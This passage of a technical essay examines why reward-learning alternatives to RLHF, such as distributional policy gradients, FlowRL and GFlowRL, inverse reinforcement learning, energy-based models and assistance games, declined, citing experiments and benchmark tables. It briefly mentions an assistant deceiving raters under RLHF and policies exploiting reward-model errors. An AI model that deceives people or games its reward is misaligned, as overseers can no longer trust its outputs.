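If the policy matches the target, the expression in brackets is zero for every answer. Suppose the base model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, and exp(βr) is 4 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. The weights are then 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 for correct answers and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for wrong ones, so Z is 1.6 and the target is an even split. At the start of training, the bracket is about −0.92 for correct answers and 0.47 for wrong ones. Moving both values towards zero raises the probability of correct answers and lowers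 that of wrong ones until they are equal.

Z differs from prompt to prompt, and nobody can compute it exactly. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained a small three-layer network to predict log Z from the language model's internal representation of the prompt. They initialized the network randomly and trained it alongside the policy.

Early in their work on FlowRL, Zhu and colleagues found that the gradients exploded, because an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens and answers could be up to 8,000 tokens long. They therefore divided the log-probabilities by the answer's length. They also reweighted answers that an older version of the policy had produced. Without this reweighting, the average score of their 7-billion-parameter model on six mathematics benchmarks dropped from 35.6% to 26.7%. With both fixes, FlowRL outperformed GRPO by about 3 percentage points at 7 billion parameters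 and by 10 at 32 billion.

### What GFlowRL changed

Ten months later, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), two of whom had also worked on FlowRL, argued in *GFlowRL* that the network for Z did more harm than good. The language model starts with billions of well-trained parameters and needs only small changes, whereas the Z network has to learn a difficult quantity from scratch in a few hundred steps.

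Liu and colleagues offered two pieces of evidence. In FlowRL's public training logs, the size of the gradient exceeded a million in 55 of 421 steps. Even without those steps, its median was more than 5,000 times GRPO's. They also replaced the output of the network that learns Z with random numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 36.19% with the random numbers and 35.61% with the learned Z.

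The second result is less surprising given that log Z multiplies ∇log π(y) in the gradient of the trajectory balance loss, just as the baseline does in DPG. By the same proof, any value that does not depend on the sampled answer leaves the average update unchanged, apart from the effects of reusing old samples and dividing by length. FlowRL also subtracts the group's average reward before computing the loss, so it already had a baseline. The noise was also small compared with the reward term, which is about 26 for the only correct answer in a group of four with Zhu and colleagues' setting of β = 15.

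Liu and colleagues replaced the network with an estimate from the group of answers that training already samples for each prompt. If the policy matched the target, βr(y) + log π_ref(y) − log π(y) would equal log Z for every answer, so GFlowRL uses the group's average of this quantity as its estimate. In the example above, the average starts at 0.28, while the true log Z is 0.47. The two agree only once the policy reaches the target. But the average balances the positive and negative errors within the group, as a baseline should, and Liu and colleagues compare it to the group average in GRPO. They also limit the influence of answers with extreme errors, a step they call flow-gap clipping.

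The table gives average accuracy in percent on the six mathematics benchmarks. The last two columns are for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

| Method | 7B | 32B | 30B (mixture) | 235B (mixture) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.0 | 22.7 | 74.5 | 81.3 |
| PPO | 32.0 | 43.3 | | |
| GRPO | 32.5 | 38.3 | 75.8 | 82.4 |
| FlowRL with learned Z | 35.6 | 48.4 | did not converge | did not converge |
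| FlowRL with random Z | 36.2 | 44.7 | | |
| GFlowRL | 40.9 | 50.4 | 78.3 | 83.4 |

These results support the engineering view, because a method that failed on large models worked once its developers removed a faulty component. A language-model judge also rated the variety of GFlowRL's solutions at 3.9 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.6 for FlowRL and 1.2 for GRPO.

However, the evidence that the network learning Z caused the gradient explosions is weaker than the evidence that GFlowRL fixes them. At 32 billion parameters, random numbers scored almost 4 points lower than the learned Z, so the network may have learned something useful at that size. The gradient statistics cover FlowRL, GFlowRL and GRPO but not the version with random numbers, which would have been the best test of whether the network caused the explosions. Removing flow-gap clipping also lowered GFlowRL's score at 7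 billion parameters from 40.9% to 37.0%, which erased most of its lead over FlowRL.

The table's comparison between methods is also less controlled than it appears. The scores for PPO, GRPO and FlowRL on the 7-billion-parameter model are identical to those Zhu and colleagues published, so Liu and colleagues probably reused them. Zhu and colleagues sampled 8 answers per prompt for GRPO and FlowRL, while the settings for GFlowRL list 16. Some of GFlowRL's improvement may come from sampling more answers.

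Because of limited computing resources, GFlowRL's run with the 235-billion-parameter model lasted only 30 steps, against 100 for GRPO, but it still scored about a point higher. In FlowRL's logs, the explosions began at step 106, so 30 steps without one are modest evidence of stability. The code experiments with the 30-billion-parameter model are better evidence because they ran for 400 steps.

One of the repairs also changed the objective. Liu and colleagues show that dividing log-probabilities by length alters the loss's target distribution. If every answer has L tokens, the factor exp(βr) becomes exp(Lβr). With their setting of β = 8, a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, and answers of 1,000 tokens, the target multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e⁸⁰⁰⁰. Wrong answers effectively vanish from this target, leaving the filtered model. A few hundred training steps probably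 stop far short of that point. Still, GFlowRL's success cannot be credited simply to better engineering of the original objective, because the engineering made the target much more like "correct answers only".

### REINFORCE and the reputation for high variance

A method can also get a reputation for a fault that no longer matters. REINFORCE fell out of favour for language models partly because researchers considered its gradients too noisy. PPO's critic reduces this noise by predicting the reward from partly written answers, but introduces bias because its predictions can be wrong.

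Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, tested whether RLHF needed this protection. Using a model based on Llama-7B, they varied the PPO setting that trades variance against bias. The version with the most variance and the least bias earned the highest reward, and the reward fell steadily as they lowered the variance and added bias. Clipping, PPO's limit on large updates, affected the loss less than 5% of the time on average, and removing it did no harm.

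They then compared complete methods on summarization and on a dialogue dataset. One method, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), samples several answers to a prompt and subtracts the average reward of the others from each answer's reward. The table shows the percentage of the time GPT-4 preferred each method's outputs to the reference answers.

| Method | Summarization (Pythia-6.9B) | Dialogue (Pythia-6.9B) | Dialogue (Llama-7B) |
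|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, four samples | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

The margin over PPO on Llama-7B is suspiciously large. PPO's answers there averaged 16 tokens, against 61 for RLOO, so the PPO run may have gone wrong. But REINFORCE also beat PPO in the other two settings, and even a tie would have shown that much of PPO's machinery was unnecessary.

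Ahmadian and colleagues argue that the model's starting point explains the result. A pretrained and fine-tuned model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step, so its samples differ less and its updates are less erratic. They attribute earlier reports of high variance to models trained from random or weak starting points, and they list Korbak and colleagues' paper among those reports.

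This explanation only partly fits DPG. Korbak and colleagues did start from a pretrained model, though a small one. The noise also came from a different source. A reward model gives every answer a score, so every sample carries some information, whereas a rare pointwise constraint gives almost every sample a weight of zero. Ahmadian and colleagues did not test DPG or any rare constraint.

By their argument, the problem should shrink as models improve. A modern assistant can often meet a constraint when the prompt asks for it. If it succeeds 10% of the time instead of once in 10,000, the standard deviation of the average weight in a batch of 256 falls from more than six times Z to about a fifth of Z. On this reasoning, gradient variance was a real obstacle with GPT-2 small but would be a poor reason to reject DPG today, at least for constraints the model already meets fairly often.

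### A fault in the arithmetic

Training can also collapse for reasons unrelated to the objective or the algorithm. To save time, developers usually sample answers with one program and compute gradients with another. Both use the same model parameters but round numbers differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. These differences multiply over a long answer. If one program's probability for each token were 0.1% higher, its probability for a 1,000-token answer would be 2.7 times as high.

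*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traced much of the instability of reinforcement learning to BF16, the number format that most developers use. BF16 covers a very wide range of values but stores them coarsely. The next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.008, compared with about 1.001 in the older FP16 format, which also uses 16 bits. Switching to FP16 made the mismatch between training and inference about 24 times smaller when measured over whole answers.

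They built a test that any sound algorithm should pass. From a standard collection of mathematics problems, they kept 1,460 that a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved in 20% to 80% of attempts, so all were within its reach. In BF16, GRPO peaked at 73% accuracy on these training problems in one software framework and 84% in another, then collapsed. Previously proposed algorithmic corrections reweight each sample to account for the mismatch. One delayed the collapse, and another prevented it but learned slowly and stopped improving at 95%. In FP16, a basic policy gradient method reached 99%, and the differences between algorithms almost disappeared.

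FP16 also helped on a 14-billion-parameter model and a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Qi and colleagues do not recommend it for every case, because very large models may produce values outside its range. But their result casts doubt on many earlier comparisons, because an algorithm that seemed better than others in BF16 may only have been less sensitive to rounding errors.

This fault cannot explain why distributional control originally declined, because its experiments used short texts and a small model. The fault could have affected the revivals, however. The mismatch tends to be larger in mixture-of-experts models, where FlowRL failed to converge, and Liu and colleagues corrected for it in GFlowRL. Rounding errors may therefore account for some of the instability they attribute to the Z network. Qi and colleagues tested only reward-maximizing algorithms, so it is unclear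 whether FlowRL would have trained stably in FP16. DPG would also be vulnerable on long answers, because its weights are ratios of whole-text probabilities.

### Why variance cannot be the whole cause

If noisy gradients had been the main obstacle, an easy remedy should have led to wider use of DPG. Korbak and colleagues published one in 2022, the year of InstructGPT, but neither it nor the *disco* toolkit a year later led to visible adoption by major laboratories. Even Liu and colleagues, who arrived at a closely related solution, trace the history of baselines from REINFORCE to GRPO without citing any work on DPG, though one reference list is only weak evidence of neglect.

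A defender of the engineering view could reasonably reply that the baseline was an incomplete remedy, because it does little for rare constraints at the start of training, and that it came too late, because RLHF already had impressive results by 2022. But if RLHF's lead kept users from adopting a better version of DPG, that lead explains more of the decline after 2022 than gradient variance does.

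The winning methods also had serious faults, which is a bigger problem for this view. PPO was hard to tune, and GRPO could collapse because of rounding errors. Developers patched these methods, replaced their components and wrote new software for them because reward maximization was improving results they cared about. Researchers put similar work into distribution matching once FlowRL promised higher scores in mathematics and code. Within ten months, they had found a fault in FlowRL, replaced the component responsible and tried the new version on a model with 235 billion parameters. The 2020 method DPG had offered control over the statistics of short texts, and hardly anyone outside one laboratory thought that was worth the same effort.

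## The view that inverse reinforcement learning had a fundamental flaw

Critics of IRL argue that behaviour does not contain enough information to reveal what people want, however much of it a developer records. Better engineering can make a noisy algorithm work, but it would not solve this problem because it cannot supply information that the data lack. If the critics are correct, language-model developers were right to learn rewards from comparisons instead, provided that comparisons do not have the same problem.

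### Rewards that make behaviour optimal

IRL describes the world as a set of states and actions. In each state, a person (the demonstrator) chooses an action that leads to a new state, and the resulting sequence of states and actions is called a trajectory. A policy, whether a person's or a machine's, gives the probability of each action in each state. The developer observes the demonstrator's policy and knows how actions change the state, but does not know the reward.

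Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the demonstrator acts optimally. A reward then fits if, in every state s, the demonstrator's action a* leads to at least as much future reward as any other action a. For rewards that depend only on the state, Oh, in the lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives the condition

Σ P(s′|s, a*) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′)

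where P(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and V(s′) is the total reward the demonstrator can expect from s′ onwards. Later rewards usually count for less, at a discount rate the developer has to choose. A reward of zero everywhere makes both sides zero, so it fits any behaviour at all. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and suggested choosing the reward that separates the observed policy most clearly from the alternatives. This excludes the zero reward, but it is only a way of settling on an answer. A wide margin is not evidence that the person cares a lot.

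Optimality is also a strong assumption. Suppose a driver takes the motorway on nine trips out of ten and the back road on the tenth. If every trip was optimal, the two routes must be equally good, and the nine-to-one ratio is no evidence that the driver prefers the motorway.

### The maximum-entropy version

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) replaced the assumption that demonstrators act optimally with a probability for every trajectory. The paper described each trajectory ζ by features f(ζ), such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and defined its reward as θ·f(ζ), where θ holds one weight per feature. It required the average features under the model to match the demonstrators' averages. Many distributions meet this requirement, so the paper chose the one with the highest entropy, −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ), which is the most evenly spread.

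The same derivation with Lagrange multipliers as for GDC's target then gives

P(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ)

The multipliers that enforce the matching are the reward weights. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally probable, and raising a trajectory's reward by 1 makes it about 2.7 times as probable relative to the others. This is GDC's formula with a uniform base model, except that the developer measures the required averages from people's behavior instead of choosing them. So this kind of IRL also produces an energy-based model.

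The developer fits θ by maximizing the probability of the observed trajectories. The gradient is the demonstrators' average feature counts minus the model's. If drivers average two left turns per trip and the model averages three, the gradient for left turns is −1, so the weight on them falls.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles of driving. On 7,403 held-out trips, the model's most likely route shared an average of 79% of its distance with the driver's route. The maximum-margin method reached 75%, and choosing the fastest route reached 72%.

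The formula is exact only when each action has only one possible outcome. A later version, maximum causal entropy, handles random outcomes correctly. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) described it as the most popular form of IRL at the time.

### Many rewards, one behaviour

The maximum-entropy model rules out a zero reward unless people behave at random, because a zero reward makes all trajectories equally likely. But other ambiguities remain. The most important is potential shaping, which gives each state s an arbitrary number Φ(s) and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

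r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose a commuter can walk to the office through a café or through a park, and the two routes take equally long. Without discounting (γ = 1), setting Φ to 5 for the café and 0 elsewhere adds 5 for entering the café and subtracts 5 for leaving it. The total for each route stays the same, so the commuter's choices can't reveal whether the 5 is there.

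Recent theory has described this ambiguity exactly. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for every reward that fits an observed policy π in a problem with a fixed number of steps:

r(s, a) = log π(a|s) − γE[ν(s′)] + ν(s)

The developer can choose any value ν for each state and time step, as long as it is zero at the end, and exactly one reward will fit the observed choices. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that this is because choices depend only on differences between the actions available in the same state. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to very general state and action spaces, and adds that the data cannot identify rewards for events that never happen.

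This ambiguity can cause harm when circumstances change. Suppose a developer infers the reward with the café bonus, then trains a robot that values each step half as much as the one before. The robot gains 5 for entering the café but loses only 2.5 for leaving, so it prefers a route the commuter never favoured. Skalse and Abate (2022) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that none of the standard models of human choice can guarantee a reward that stays correct under every discount rate or every change in how the world responds to actions.

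### Separating values from irrationality

All of this assumes that the developer knows how people turn their values into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward and a planner, the procedure that turns the reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's biases. The developer sees only the policy and has to infer the reward and the planner from it.

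Consider someone who chooses tea over coffee every morning. Three explanations fit equally well:

| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Tea |
| Anti-rational: picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Tea |
| Indifferent: picks tea whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | Tea |

A helpful machine should serve tea under the first explanation and coffee under the second, and under the third it doesn't matter which it serves. The same construction works for any policy. If the reward is 1 for whatever the person does in each state and 0 for everything else, a rational planner reproduces the policy exactly. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner anti-rational leaves every choice unchanged. More observation cannot help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the developer knows the whole policy.

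Any reward fits any policy, since the planner might ignore the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann combine this with an earlier result about regret, which is how much less reward a policy earns than the best one available. Whatever policy a machine follows, there is some reward that the developer cannot rule out and under which the policy's regret is at least half the largest possible.

Scientists usually respond to such problems by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces an explanation. A few lines of code can construct any of the three explanations from the policy, and no explanation can be much simpler than the policy it has to produce, so the three are close to the simplest possible. A realistic explanation would need more detail, such as how much an irrelevant number sways the price a person will pay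 for chocolate. A realistic explanation and its exact opposite are also almost equally simple, because reversing both the planner and the reward takes little code.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that realistic explanations are more complex, and they label this claim a conjecture. Program length also depends on the programming language. A developer could design a language in which the right explanation is short, but would need to know the right explanation first.

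The result rules out inferring values with no assumptions about people, which no practical IRL method tries to do. The maximum-entropy model, for example, assumes in advance how people turn their values into actions. But it treats mistakes as random, and people also make systematic ones. Someone who snacks every night while trying to lose weight will appear to value the snacks more than the weight loss, and more data would make the developer more confident in this wrong conclusion.

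### When the model of the person is wrong

Skalse and Abate studied how wrong the assumed model of human choice can be before the inferred reward becomes misleading. Their weaker standard requires the inferred reward to have the same best policies as the true reward, and their stronger standard requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

The assumption that demonstrators act optimally fails both standards if they depart from it at all. Boltzmann rationality is more forgiving. It assumes that the probability of choosing an action is proportional to the exponential of a constant times the best future reward the action can lead to, where the constant controls how random the choices are. This model meets the weaker standard if the demonstrator chooses every action at least occasionally and the best ones most often. It meets the stronger standard only if the developer is wrong about nothing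 except how random the demonstrator's choices are. The same is true of maximum causal entropy.

Suppose someone likes tea best, then water, then coffee, but out of habit chooses tea 60% of the time, coffee 30% and water 10%. A developer who assumes Boltzmann rationality would conclude that this person prefers coffee to water. A machine that maximizes the inferred reward would correctly serve tea, but would serve coffee instead of water when the tea ran out.

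Even the standard models can lead to different conclusions from the same data. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes, two of which begin with the same turn. Their model gives each route a probability of one third. A Boltzmann-rational driver first chooses between two turns that look equally good, so the route with its own first turn gets a probability of one half and the other two get one quarter each. If drivers use each route a third of the time, a developer who assumes Boltzmann rationality will wrongly infer that the separate route is worse by log 2, or about 0.7, solely because of the choice of model.

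The 2022 results require exact agreement about the best policies or the ranking, so they do not show that small errors in the model cause large errors in the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, addressed this by measuring the distance between rewards, which is zero when they rank all policies alike. They concluded that very mild errors in the model can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. This is a serious warning for anyone who wants to learn a person's real preferences, but Skalse and Abate do not estimate how often real people's behaviour leads to errors of that size.

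### Replies to the objections

One reply is that much of the ambiguity is harmless. Abbeel and Ng showed in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) that a policy can perform almost as well as the demonstrator under the true reward, even if the developer never finds that reward. If the true reward is a weighted sum of features, θ·f, a policy with the same average features as the demonstrator earns the same average reward whatever the weights θ are.

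That guarantee covers only matching the demonstrator's performance, but Skalse and Abate's 2024 paper includes a stronger one. If people are Boltzmann-rational or maximize causal entropy, and the developer assumes the correct discount rate and effects of actions, any reward that perfectly fits their policy ranks all policies in the right order. Potential shaping is then harmless even if the developer trains a policy to do much better than the demonstrator. The guarantee may not extend to several agents with different goals. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) shows that observing one fixed pair of policies is sometimes not enough to find even a reward that preserves the agents' strategic behaviour.

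Another reply is that developers can make assumptions about people. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) points out that economists who study sequences of choices have faced the same identification problem for decades. They use nearly the same mathematics and settle the ambiguity by adding assumptions. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes such normalizations from both fields. Other researchers assume that only a few states or actions carry a reward. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves call for "normative assumptions" about which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They note that people often agree about when others are being irrational, so people must already share some such assumptions.

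These assumptions could be wrong, but IRL has worked on a large scale with simple ones. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps model with 360 million parameters, trained on 110 million trips, that improved route quality by 16 to 24%. Navigation suits IRL because the roads are known and people make similar choices repeatedly. The result is hard to reconcile with the claim that IRL is unworkable in principle, though it does not prove that the model found drivers' true values.

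Developers can also collect more informative data. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies a machine that acts for a person in a series of tasks and receives a demonstration whenever its choice surprises the person. Different tasks can reveal differences between rewards that look identical in a single task. This helps with potential shaping, but not with the tea drinker, because all three explanations can be extended to every new task. Assistance games, in which the person acts knowing that the machine is trying to learn from them, still require a model of how that person behaves.

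### Whether RLHF has the same flaws

RLHF also infers a reward from human choices. Its usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, gives the probability that a rater prefers answer y to answer y′ as

σ(r(y) − r(y′)) = exp(r(y)) / [exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′))]

Zeng and colleagues trace this formula to random utility theory, which assumes that a person adds random noise to the reward of each option and picks the highest total. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its reward. Rawat and Rust derive the choice probabilities used in IRL from the same assumption, so the two methods share a model of choice and apply it to different data.

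They also share the reward ambiguity. In RLHF, adding a constant to the reward of every answer to the same prompt changes no comparison. Zeng and colleagues note that the reward becomes unique only if the developer fixes its value for a reference answer. For text, IRL has exactly the same ambiguity. The state is the text so far, each action adds a token, and the result is certain. Without discounting, the formula for rewards that fit a policy gives each token a reward of log π(token) − ν(next text) + ν(current text). Adding these up over an answer y to a prompt x cancels every intermediate ν and leaves

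log π(y|x) + ν(x)

The term ν(x) is constant for each prompt, as in RLHF, so it doesn't affect which answers a policy should prefer. A developer who rejects IRL because of this term would have to reject RLHF too.

In the same formula, the inferred reward is, apart from the constant, the log-probability that the demonstrators would write the answer. With unlimited data and no restrictions on the reward, maximum-entropy IRL therefore learns no more than copying the demonstrators would. Any improvement over copying must come from restrictions on the reward, the effects of finite data, or a different use of the reward in training.

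Armstrong and Mindermann's problem applies fully to comparisons, since a comparison is a state with two actions. Suppose a rater has the reward −r and tends to pick the answer they value less. This rater chooses y over y′ with probability σ(−r(y′) − (−r(y))), which equals σ(r(y) − r(y′)). A rational rater with reward r would make the same choices with exactly the same probabilities. Few raters behave this way, but many may have systematic biases. If they favour long answers because length looks like effort, the reward model will learn to reward length.

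RLHF developers can also misjudge how people choose. Suppose 60% of raters strongly prefer short answers and 40% strongly prefer long ones. The Bradley-Terry model fits these preferences with a single reward that is 0.4 higher for short answers, as if every rater were nearly indifferent. Demonstrations from two groups of writers would cause a similar problem. Skalse and Abate's theorems concern policies observed across states, so they don't directly measure the size of such errors when the data are comparisons. But their findings on wrong assumptions about discount rates and the effects of actions matter less for IRL on single answers than in robotics, because the developer knows exactly how each token changes the text.

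### Where comparisons have an advantage

The two kinds of data do differ in what people must do to produce them. A rater sees both answers before choosing. The maximum-entropy model in effect assumes that a writer has chosen from every possible text, and Zeng and colleagues list this assumption of complete knowledge as a limitation. If someone writes a clumsy apology because they couldn't think of a better one, the model treats their failure to write the better one as evidence that it was worse. Skalse and Abate cite earlier work in which mistakes about the available options were sometimes catastrophic for IRL.

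Comparisons can also cover answers that good writers almost never produce. If writers are rude once in 10,000 replies, a developer needs about a million demonstrations to see 100 rude ones, whereas raters can compare 100 rude replies with polite ones in an afternoon. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* includes a related result, that the error bound for recovering an exact reward grows as the rarest action becomes less likely. A policy in training may try rude replies, so its reward has to be accurate for them too.

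A comparison gives at most one bit of information and can only rank the two answers on offer, while a demonstration can show a better one. For language models, the case for comparisons therefore rests on their asking less of people and on which answers they cover. These are good reasons to collect comparisons, but they do not show that inferring rewards from demonstrations is fundamentally flawed or that developers should use only one kind of data.

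The timing is also evidence that the flaw was not the main cause of IRL's decline. Ng and Russell described degeneracy in their 2000 paper, and IRL research grew for many years afterwards. Skalse and Abate's first misspecification paper appeared in December 2022, after InstructGPT had made RLHF the method to copy. Armstrong and Mindermann published early enough to influence developers' choice of method, but their argument gave no reason to trust raters' comparisons more than writers' demonstrations.

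## The view that computing cost decided

A method can be sound in theory and well engineered, and still be abandoned because it needs too much computation for what it delivers. Energy-based targets and IRL both involve calculations that nobody can carry out exactly for a language model, and even approximating them can take a lot of computation. How much this matters depends on whether the computation is needed only once, during training, or again for every output.

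### The cost of each output

Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation*, gave each possible continuation x of a prompt the weight

P_LM(x) exp(−E(x))

where P_LM is an ordinary language model and E, the energy, comes from a second network that reads the whole text. Their vocabulary had 50,096 tokens and their continuations were 40 tokens long, so Z is a sum over about 10¹⁸⁸ continuations. Gibbs sampling, which revises one token at a time, would also be slow. It would need one run of the energy network for every word in the vocabulary at every position, or about two million runs for a single pass through the text.

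Deng and colleagues avoided computing Z or sampling from the target during training by training E as a classifier that separates human text from continuations the language model had already written. But generation took much more computation, because they drew 10,000 continuations from the language model for each output. A 40-token output therefore required generating 400,000 tokens. They computed the energy of each continuation and picked one with probability proportional to exp(−E). For example, three candidates with energies of 0, 1 and 2 would have chances of 67%, 24% and 9%.

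The benefit was modest. Human raters preferred the continuations produced with one version of the energy network to the base model's for 56% of prompts. On news text, perplexity (roughly, how many tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better) fell from 17.6 to 14.6. But rearranging the base model's 203 million parameters into 24 layers instead of 12 lowered it to 14.9 with no extra sampling. Adding an energy network to the deeper model reduced perplexity to 13.0, so the two improvements were partly independent, but a developer with a limited budget would still have started with the deeper model.

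Pointwise constraints make the sampling problem worse. The exact way to sample from a filtered model is to generate texts from the base model until one passes the check. If 1 in 10,000 passes, this takes 10,000 generations on average, and a fixed batch of 10,000 would contain no acceptable text 37% of the time.

DPG moves this computation into training. In Korbak and colleagues' small-batch test, the policy put "amazing" in half its texts after a million training samples, so an acceptable text took about two attempts. The base model would have needed a million samples to produce just 100 acceptable texts. This comparison leaves out the computation used for training updates, and the policy only approximates the target. Even so, the amount of computation exact sampling requires is a reason to use DPG, rather than reject it, for any system with many users.

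Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, combined training with filtering. They argued that training alone cannot make a language model match the filtered model exactly, so they trained a policy to approximate the filtered model and then rejected any samples that still violated the constraint. Every final output then meets the constraint, and fewer samples are rejected when the policy is closer to the filtered model.

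The same reasoning explains BOND and similar methods, which *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) describes as attempts to avoid generating N answers to every question. A larger N also makes it easier to find answers that exploit the reward model's errors, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out, so computation is not the only limit on N.

### The cost of each reward

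In classical IRL, the developer has to solve a full reinforcement learning problem for every update to the reward, because each update requires comparing the demonstrators' behaviour with that of the best policy for the current reward. If fitting the reward takes 100 updates and each policy takes a day to train, the whole process takes 100 days. In RLHF, the developer can fit the reward model to a fixed set of human comparisons and then train the policy once.

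On a road map, IRL's inner problem is manageable because a computer can calculate the probabilities of routes directly. For a language model, solving it means training the policy, but developers don't have to finish that training before each update to the reward. GAIL and AIRL, adversarial methods from 2016–17, alternate between small updates to the reward and small updates to the policy. The most obvious computational burden of IRL therefore had a partial remedy before RLHF became standard for language models.

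### What laboratories said about cost

Generating a 1,000-token answer takes 1,000 successive runs of the network, because each token depends on the ones before it. Processing an existing answer takes only one run, since all the tokens are already available. According to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), PPO and GRPO both have to generate answers throughout training, and PPO needs more computation than GRPO because of its critic. DPO avoids this generation, so its computation resembles that of ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

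Meta chose DPO for Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the developers also tried PPO, but DPO used less computation on their large models and gave better results, most clearly on tests of how well a model follows instructions. Because DPO had both advantages, this example does not show what Meta would have done if PPO had performed better but required more compute. Meta also trained mainly on recent preference data collected with the best models from earlier rounds. This kept the pairs closer to what the current policy would write, which recovered some of the benefit of fresh samples.

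DPO needs less computing than PPO, but it can favor answers that its training comparisons don't cover. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) gives an example with three possible answers, where the comparisons cover only the first two. DPO can minimize its loss while giving 90% of the probability to the third answer, which the reference model never produces. PPO's KL penalty prevents this. Zeng and colleagues also report a dialogue test in which PPO beat DPO, although DPO beat PPO in Ahmadian and colleagues' dialogue tests.

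Later recipes from other laboratories, such as those for DeepSeek-V4 and Gemma 3, included the generation that Meta had avoided. The need to save computation still influenced details such as GRPO's lack of a critic, but laboratories were willing to use a lot of computation on sampling when they expected it to improve reasoning.

### Planning over unknown goals

In an assistance game, a relative of IRL, a person and a machine act together for the same reward, but only the person knows what it is, so the machine has to infer it while helping. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) argues that assistance games give an assistant less reason to deceive people than RLHF does, because the assistant's reward depends on the person's actual goal and not on their rating. The paper also explains that researchers had largely dismissed the idea for complex tasks because it seemed to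 require intractable planning and an accurate model of how people behave.

The planning takes a lot of computation because the machine has to calculate how the person might respond to each action, what each response would reveal about the goal, and what to do next. With ten possible actions and ten responses to each, looking three rounds ahead means comparing a million sequences. The machine also needs a probability for every goal the person might have. Earlier studies used fewer than 20 goals.

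Laidlaw and colleagues tested a much larger problem, in which an assistant helps someone build a house in a version of Minecraft. Only the person sees the plan. The grid measures 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Each correct action on a block earns one point, and each incorrect one loses a point.

With PPO, the assistant learned to build almost nothing because most of its guesses early in training were wrong. AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from acting on it. One part of its network predicts which of ten block types belongs at each location, which requires about 11,000 probabilities instead of 10⁴⁰⁰. Another part predicts the person's next action. A search procedure then simulates the results of different actions, and the policy learns to imitate the search. The method extends AlphaZero, a 2017 system that reached superhuman strength at Go and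 chess.

The table gives results with two simulated people. The first imitates recorded human players, and the second combines imitation with planning, which made its building speed more realistic. The "Imitation" assistant was fine-tuned on recordings of a human expert.

| Simulated person | Assistant | House completed | Person's block actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | 70.8% | 200 | |
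| | Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| Second | None | 90.0% | 245 | |
| | Imitation | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero worked equally well without the search once training had finished, so the search requires computing power only during training.

Laidlaw and colleagues also tested the assistants with real people. Each participant built the same house five times: once for practice, then alone and with each of three assistants in random order. Participants rated the imitation assistant 1.7 for helpfulness on a five-point scale, AssistanceZero 3.1 and a human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. The study did not include an assistant trained with RLHF, because Laidlaw and colleagues thought raters would struggle to judge isolated actions such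 as a step to the left. The study therefore shows that large assistance games are feasible, but not that they work better than RLHF.

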